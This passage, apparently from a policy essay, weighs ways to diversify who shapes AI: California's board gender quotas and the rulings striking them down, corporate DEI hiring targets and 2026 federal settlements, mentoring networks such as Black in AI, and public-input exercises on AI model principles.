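In 2018 California became the first US state to require women on company boards. Its law, SB 826, required listed companies with headquarters in the state to have at least one woman on their boards by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021, boards of five needed two women and larger boards needed three. The state could fine a company $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for each later one, but it never fined any. A second law, AB 979, set similar requirements for directors from "underrepresented communities", meaning ethnic minorities and LGBT people.

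Women's average share of board seats at California companies rose from 15.8% in 2018 to 23.2% in 2020, according to NBER's *The Impact of California’s Gender Quotas for Corporate Boards* (2021). Some of this increase would have happened without the state's quota law, because boards in other states were adding women too. *How do Firms Respond to Gender Quotas?* (Gopal, 2025) accounted for that by comparing California companies that had all-male boards in 2017 with similar companies elsewhere. The law reduced the share of all-male boards among these California companies by 24 percentage points.

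Gopal found signs that some companies sidelined the new directors. Many added a seat instead of replacing a man, and affected companies became slightly less likely to put women on the audit committee, which checks the accounts. This was more common on large boards and in male-dominated industries, which would describe many AI companies. The new directors seem to have had a fuller role on smaller boards.

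The finding about directors' contacts may be the most useful one for AI companies. Among new directors at US listed companies between 2015 and 2020, 61% of the men and 39% of the women had an earlier employment connection to the board. The quota cut the share of directors with such ties by 3 percentage points. It had no effect on directors' education or industry background, although slightly fewer had previously served as executives or on boards. Companies could evidently find qualified women when they looked beyond people they already knew.

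Researchers disagree about whether board gender quotas hurt companies financially. Gopal found no harm to financial performance up to 2021 and possibly a small gain. Cheng, in *Corporate Gender Quotas Under the Lens*, reports that return on assets fell by about 9.5% for each woman added, and attributes this to companies investing more in research and other long-term projects. This is plausible, but the study can't yet show that the investments paid off. The NBER summary reports that share prices fell mainly at companies that kept the male directors with the least shareholder support, which suggests that investors worried more about entrenched boards than about a shortage of qualified women.

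It is also unclear whether the quota helped women below the board. Cheng found that women gained more officer posts than men did, but only by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Wu (2025) found that the number of female executives fell in the short term. Studies of Norway's quota also found little benefit for other women in the same companies.

### Why the courts struck the rules down

Judges in Los Angeles held in April and May 2022 that the two California laws violated the equal protection clause of the state's constitution. In the case about women, the judge found that the state had neither shown that it needed a gender-based rule nor considered gender-neutral alternatives, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Judge Rules That Gender Quotas for Corporate Board Members Violate the California Constitution* (2022). A federal court later also struck down AB 979.

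The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the law rested on stereotypes, since its text assumed that women are more averse to risk and more likely to obey corporate law. This is a strong objection to that justification because, as the surveys of attitudes to AI show, averages for women and men are a poor guide to any one candidate. California would have had a better argument if it had relied on the evidence about contacts. But that evidence also suggests a gender-neutral remedy, such as requiring companies to advertise board seats or to interview people whom no director has worked with.

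Alphabet and Anthropic each had two women directors when last counted, so each would need a third to meet SB 826's requirement. But the law never applied to private companies, including California's AI start-ups.

Nasdaq, the stock exchange where many technology companies list their shares, tried a milder rule. Companies had to publish figures on their directors' diversity and either have at least two "diverse" directors or explain why not, as Cahill's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules* (2025) describes. In December 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the rule by nine votes to eight because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had approved it, lacked the authority to do so. The ruling left open whether companies may pursue diversity themselves. Nasdaq chose not to appeal, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Nasdaq concedes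 invalidation of board diversity rule* (2024).

Disclosure fell sharply afterwards. According to Brady (2025), 85% of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized US listed companies, disclosed their directors' race and ethnicity in 2024, but 45% did in 2025. Among the S&P 500, the share fell from 98% to 66%. Many of those companies list on the New York Stock Exchange, which Nasdaq's rule never covered, so fear of lawsuits and pressure from the federal government probably contributed too.

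Board membership has changed much less. *Q1 2026 Equilar Gender Diversity Index* (Chen, 2026) reports that women held 29.9% of Russell 3000 board seats in early 2026, down from 30.3% a year earlier. Women were only 24.3% of new directors. If a tenth of seats changed hands each year and departing directors had the same gender mix as current ones, women's share would fall by about half a percentage point a year. It would fall more slowly if most of those leaving were older men.

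### Company targets and the federal government

Before 2025, many large US companies set goals for the make-up of their workforce, required recruiters to interview a diverse group of finalists, and ran mentoring schemes. In 2020, Google set a 2025 deadline for increasing the share of its leaders from under-represented groups by 30%. *Google scraps diversity hiring goals* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that by 2024, Black people's share of leadership had roughly doubled to 5.1%, while Hispanic people's had risen from 3.7% to 4.3% and women's from 26.7% to 32.8%.

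Liedtke concludes that Google's leadership did not change dramatically, but the company probably met its goal. The combined Black and Hispanic share of leaders rose from 6.3% to 9.4%. That is only about three more leaders in every hundred, but it is an increase of about half because the share started so low. It is hard to say how much the goal contributed to the increase, since many companies were recruiting Black managers after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

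These figures cover the whole company. No large developer appears to have published a before-and-after comparison for its AI staff, so there is no measure of whether hiring targets have changed who builds AI models.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against "illegal" diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. Contractors must certify that they run none. Under the False Claims Act, a company that certifies this falsely can owe three times the government's losses. Two weeks after the order, Google, which sells cloud services to federal agencies, told staff that it was ending its diversity hiring goals. Meta had already ended its DEI program and Amazon had halted parts of its own.

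The threat led to settlements in 2026. IBM agreed in April to pay $17.1 million while denying the allegations, as Steptoe's *New Era in FCA Enforcement* reports. The government objected to practices including workforce demographic goals, pay tied to meeting them and diverse interview slates, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *No Longer Abstract* (2026). Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million in August. In November Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $29.5 million over a bonus program that allegedly discriminated against white workers, according to Miller's *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5M to resolve racial bias claims* (2026). These sums are small for companies of this size, and losing federal contracts would cost them far more.

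IBM settled, so no judge decided whether its practices broke the law. A district judge had blocked parts of Trump's DEI orders as likely violations of free speech and due process, according to Constangy's *Court lifts nationwide injunction on Trump’s DEI orders*. In February 2026 a federal appeals court lifted that block. According to Potomac Law's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction on Anti DEI Executive Orders*, the court considered only whether the orders were unconstitutional on their face and did not rule on the legality of any specific program. Companies therefore still have to guess which programs the government will call illegal.

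### The arguments about merit

The legal case against targets starts from individual rights. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from treating people differently because of race or sex, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else. Officials also appeal to merit. In the Justice Department's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026), one says that merit drives opportunity and promotion, "Not someone’s sex or race".

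Interview slates show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a company interviews four finalists and requires at least one to be a woman. If the top four candidates on paper are men, the fourth loses his interview to a woman who ranked slightly lower. If fourth-ranked finalists get the job one time in ten, he has lost a 10% chance of a job because of his sex. Supporters reply that the ranking is unreliable because it rewards contacts and self-promotion, and that the company may find a better engineer by looking further. Both arguments can be right, because the legal question is whether a particular person lost an opportunity, while the company cares about the overall quality of its hires.

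Evidence that companies overlook good candidates supports keeping some form of wider search. Google's Black technical hires rose faster between 2020 and 2021 than the supply of graduates can explain, and California's quota brought in directors with similar education and industry experience. A company can search more widely without considering anyone's race or sex, for instance by recruiting at more universities or scoring every interview against the same questions. Tying managers' pay to demographic results is much harder to defend, since it rewards managers for the outcome however they reach it.

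Some of the retreat is in language. *DEI in Transition* (Tonello, 2025) reports that, among the 100 largest US listed companies, 78% of information technology companies substantially changed how they described DEI in their 2025 annual filings, compared with 53% overall. Yet more boards than before reported that a committee formally oversaw DEI. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether those committees protect the programs or protect the company from lawsuits, especially now that some of the largest companies have stopped publishing diversity reports.

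### Mentoring and support networks

Women in Machine Learning has run workshops for researchers since 2006, mostly alongside the conference now called NeurIPS. Timnit Gebru and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe started Black in AI in 2017, after Gebru counted six Black people among about 8,500 attendees at the previous year's conference. Both groups help members present work, find mentors and meet employers, and Black in AI also helps people apply to graduate school. UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI began in 2022 with 17 experts who advise governments and companies on including women in the design and governance of AI.

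Supporters of networks such as Black in AI say they give newcomers the contacts that others get from supervisors and former colleagues. Critics say the networks rely on under-represented people, often unpaid, to solve a problem those people did not create, without changing employers' habits. Networks also can't remove some obstacles. In 2018 and 2019, Canada refused visas to dozens of researchers who had planned to attend Black in AI's workshops there.

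Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the three affects members' careers or the advice governments follow. Attendance is easy to count but is weak evidence of either effect, because people who join a network may be more ambitious than those who don't. The share of women among AI authors and inventors has stayed flat since 2010 even with Women in Machine Learning active throughout, but it might have fallen without the group.

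Better evidence comes from economics. The American Economic Association ran a mentoring workshop for junior women professors and chose participants by lottery. Donna Ginther and colleagues reported in 2020 that the women who got a place were more likely to stay in academia and to win tenure at a highly ranked university. AI networks with more applicants than places could run the same test at almost no extra cost.

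Evidence on mentoring inside companies is weaker. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 US workplaces over three decades and reported in 2006 that mentoring and networking had modest effects on the diversity of managers. Making particular staff responsible for results worked better, and diversity training had the least effect. Mentoring is probably lawful if it is open to everyone, but the government alleged, among other things, that IBM considered race or sex in giving access to training.

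### Asking the public

A developer or government can also seek outside views without changing its staff. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on each other's statements and could add their own. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own list. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's.

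The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did about equally well at language and mathematics. The researchers compared only one model of each kind, so some of the difference in bias may be luck. They also decided which statements to remove as duplicates or off topic, and how to word the principles, so participants had less control than the word "collective" suggests. Anthropic later added a principle from the public's list, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train Claude 3 in 2024.

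In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible chatbot answers, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages and rejected other changes, including one that would have let its models write political messages tailored to particular readers. Publishing the rejections was useful because outsiders could see where the company had overruled the participants.

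Citizens' assemblies recruit members by lottery, give them time with experts and ask for joint recommendations. In 2024, sixty randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends discussing AI and presented their conclusions to ministers, who had no duty to act on them. Public discussion had a clearer influence in Taiwan, where the digital ministry gathered about 450 people online in March 2024 to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. A law passed that July requires platforms to verify advertisers and disclose the use of such images. Ministers already wanted to act on fraud, so the discussion may have affected the law's content more than the decision to pass it.

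Affected groups can also defeat a proposal when they are well organised. Britain consulted in 2024 and 2025 on letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. Only 3% of respondents to the online questionnaire supported the plan, and ministers later dropped it as their preferred option. Most respondents came from the creative industries, and well-known musicians and members of the House of Lords backed them. People with less money and fame, such as data workers or benefit claimants, would find it harder to do the same.

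In a classic 1969 criticism, the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder and put consultation in the middle, among the forms of tokenism, because people can speak without any assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Mona Sloane and colleagues applied this to machine learning in 2020 and warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses consultation to make its decisions look legitimate. The cases above partly support these criticisms, since Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions, the participants and which answers to adopt. But public input did change a model's training principles and the Model Spec, so consultation can be useful even when the public has no power to decide.

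### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Evidence of effect | Legal risk | Shift in authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance rules for public panels | Balanced membership, but the rules' own contribution is unknown | Low | Members gain a say, mostly over advice |
| Board quotas | Strong for membership, mixed for profits and other women's careers | Very high in the United States, lower in Europe | New directors get a vote |
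| Hiring and promotion targets | Google's leadership changed, but nobody has published results for AI staff | High in the United States | Only if new staff reach senior jobs |
| Mentoring and networks | A good trial in economics, none in AI | Low if open to everyone | None directly |
| Public input | A few changes to models and laws | Low | Organisers usually keep the decision |

Board quotas rank highest on evidence and authority but are the least available to American companies. Wider searches for directors and staff would keep some of the benefit at much lower legal risk, though the evidence for them is indirect. An AI company could also give public input more weight by promising in advance either to adopt any proposal that passes a set level of support or to publish its reasons for refusing. Unless a law or contract backed that promise, the company could withdraw it as easily as Google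 withdrew its hiring goals.
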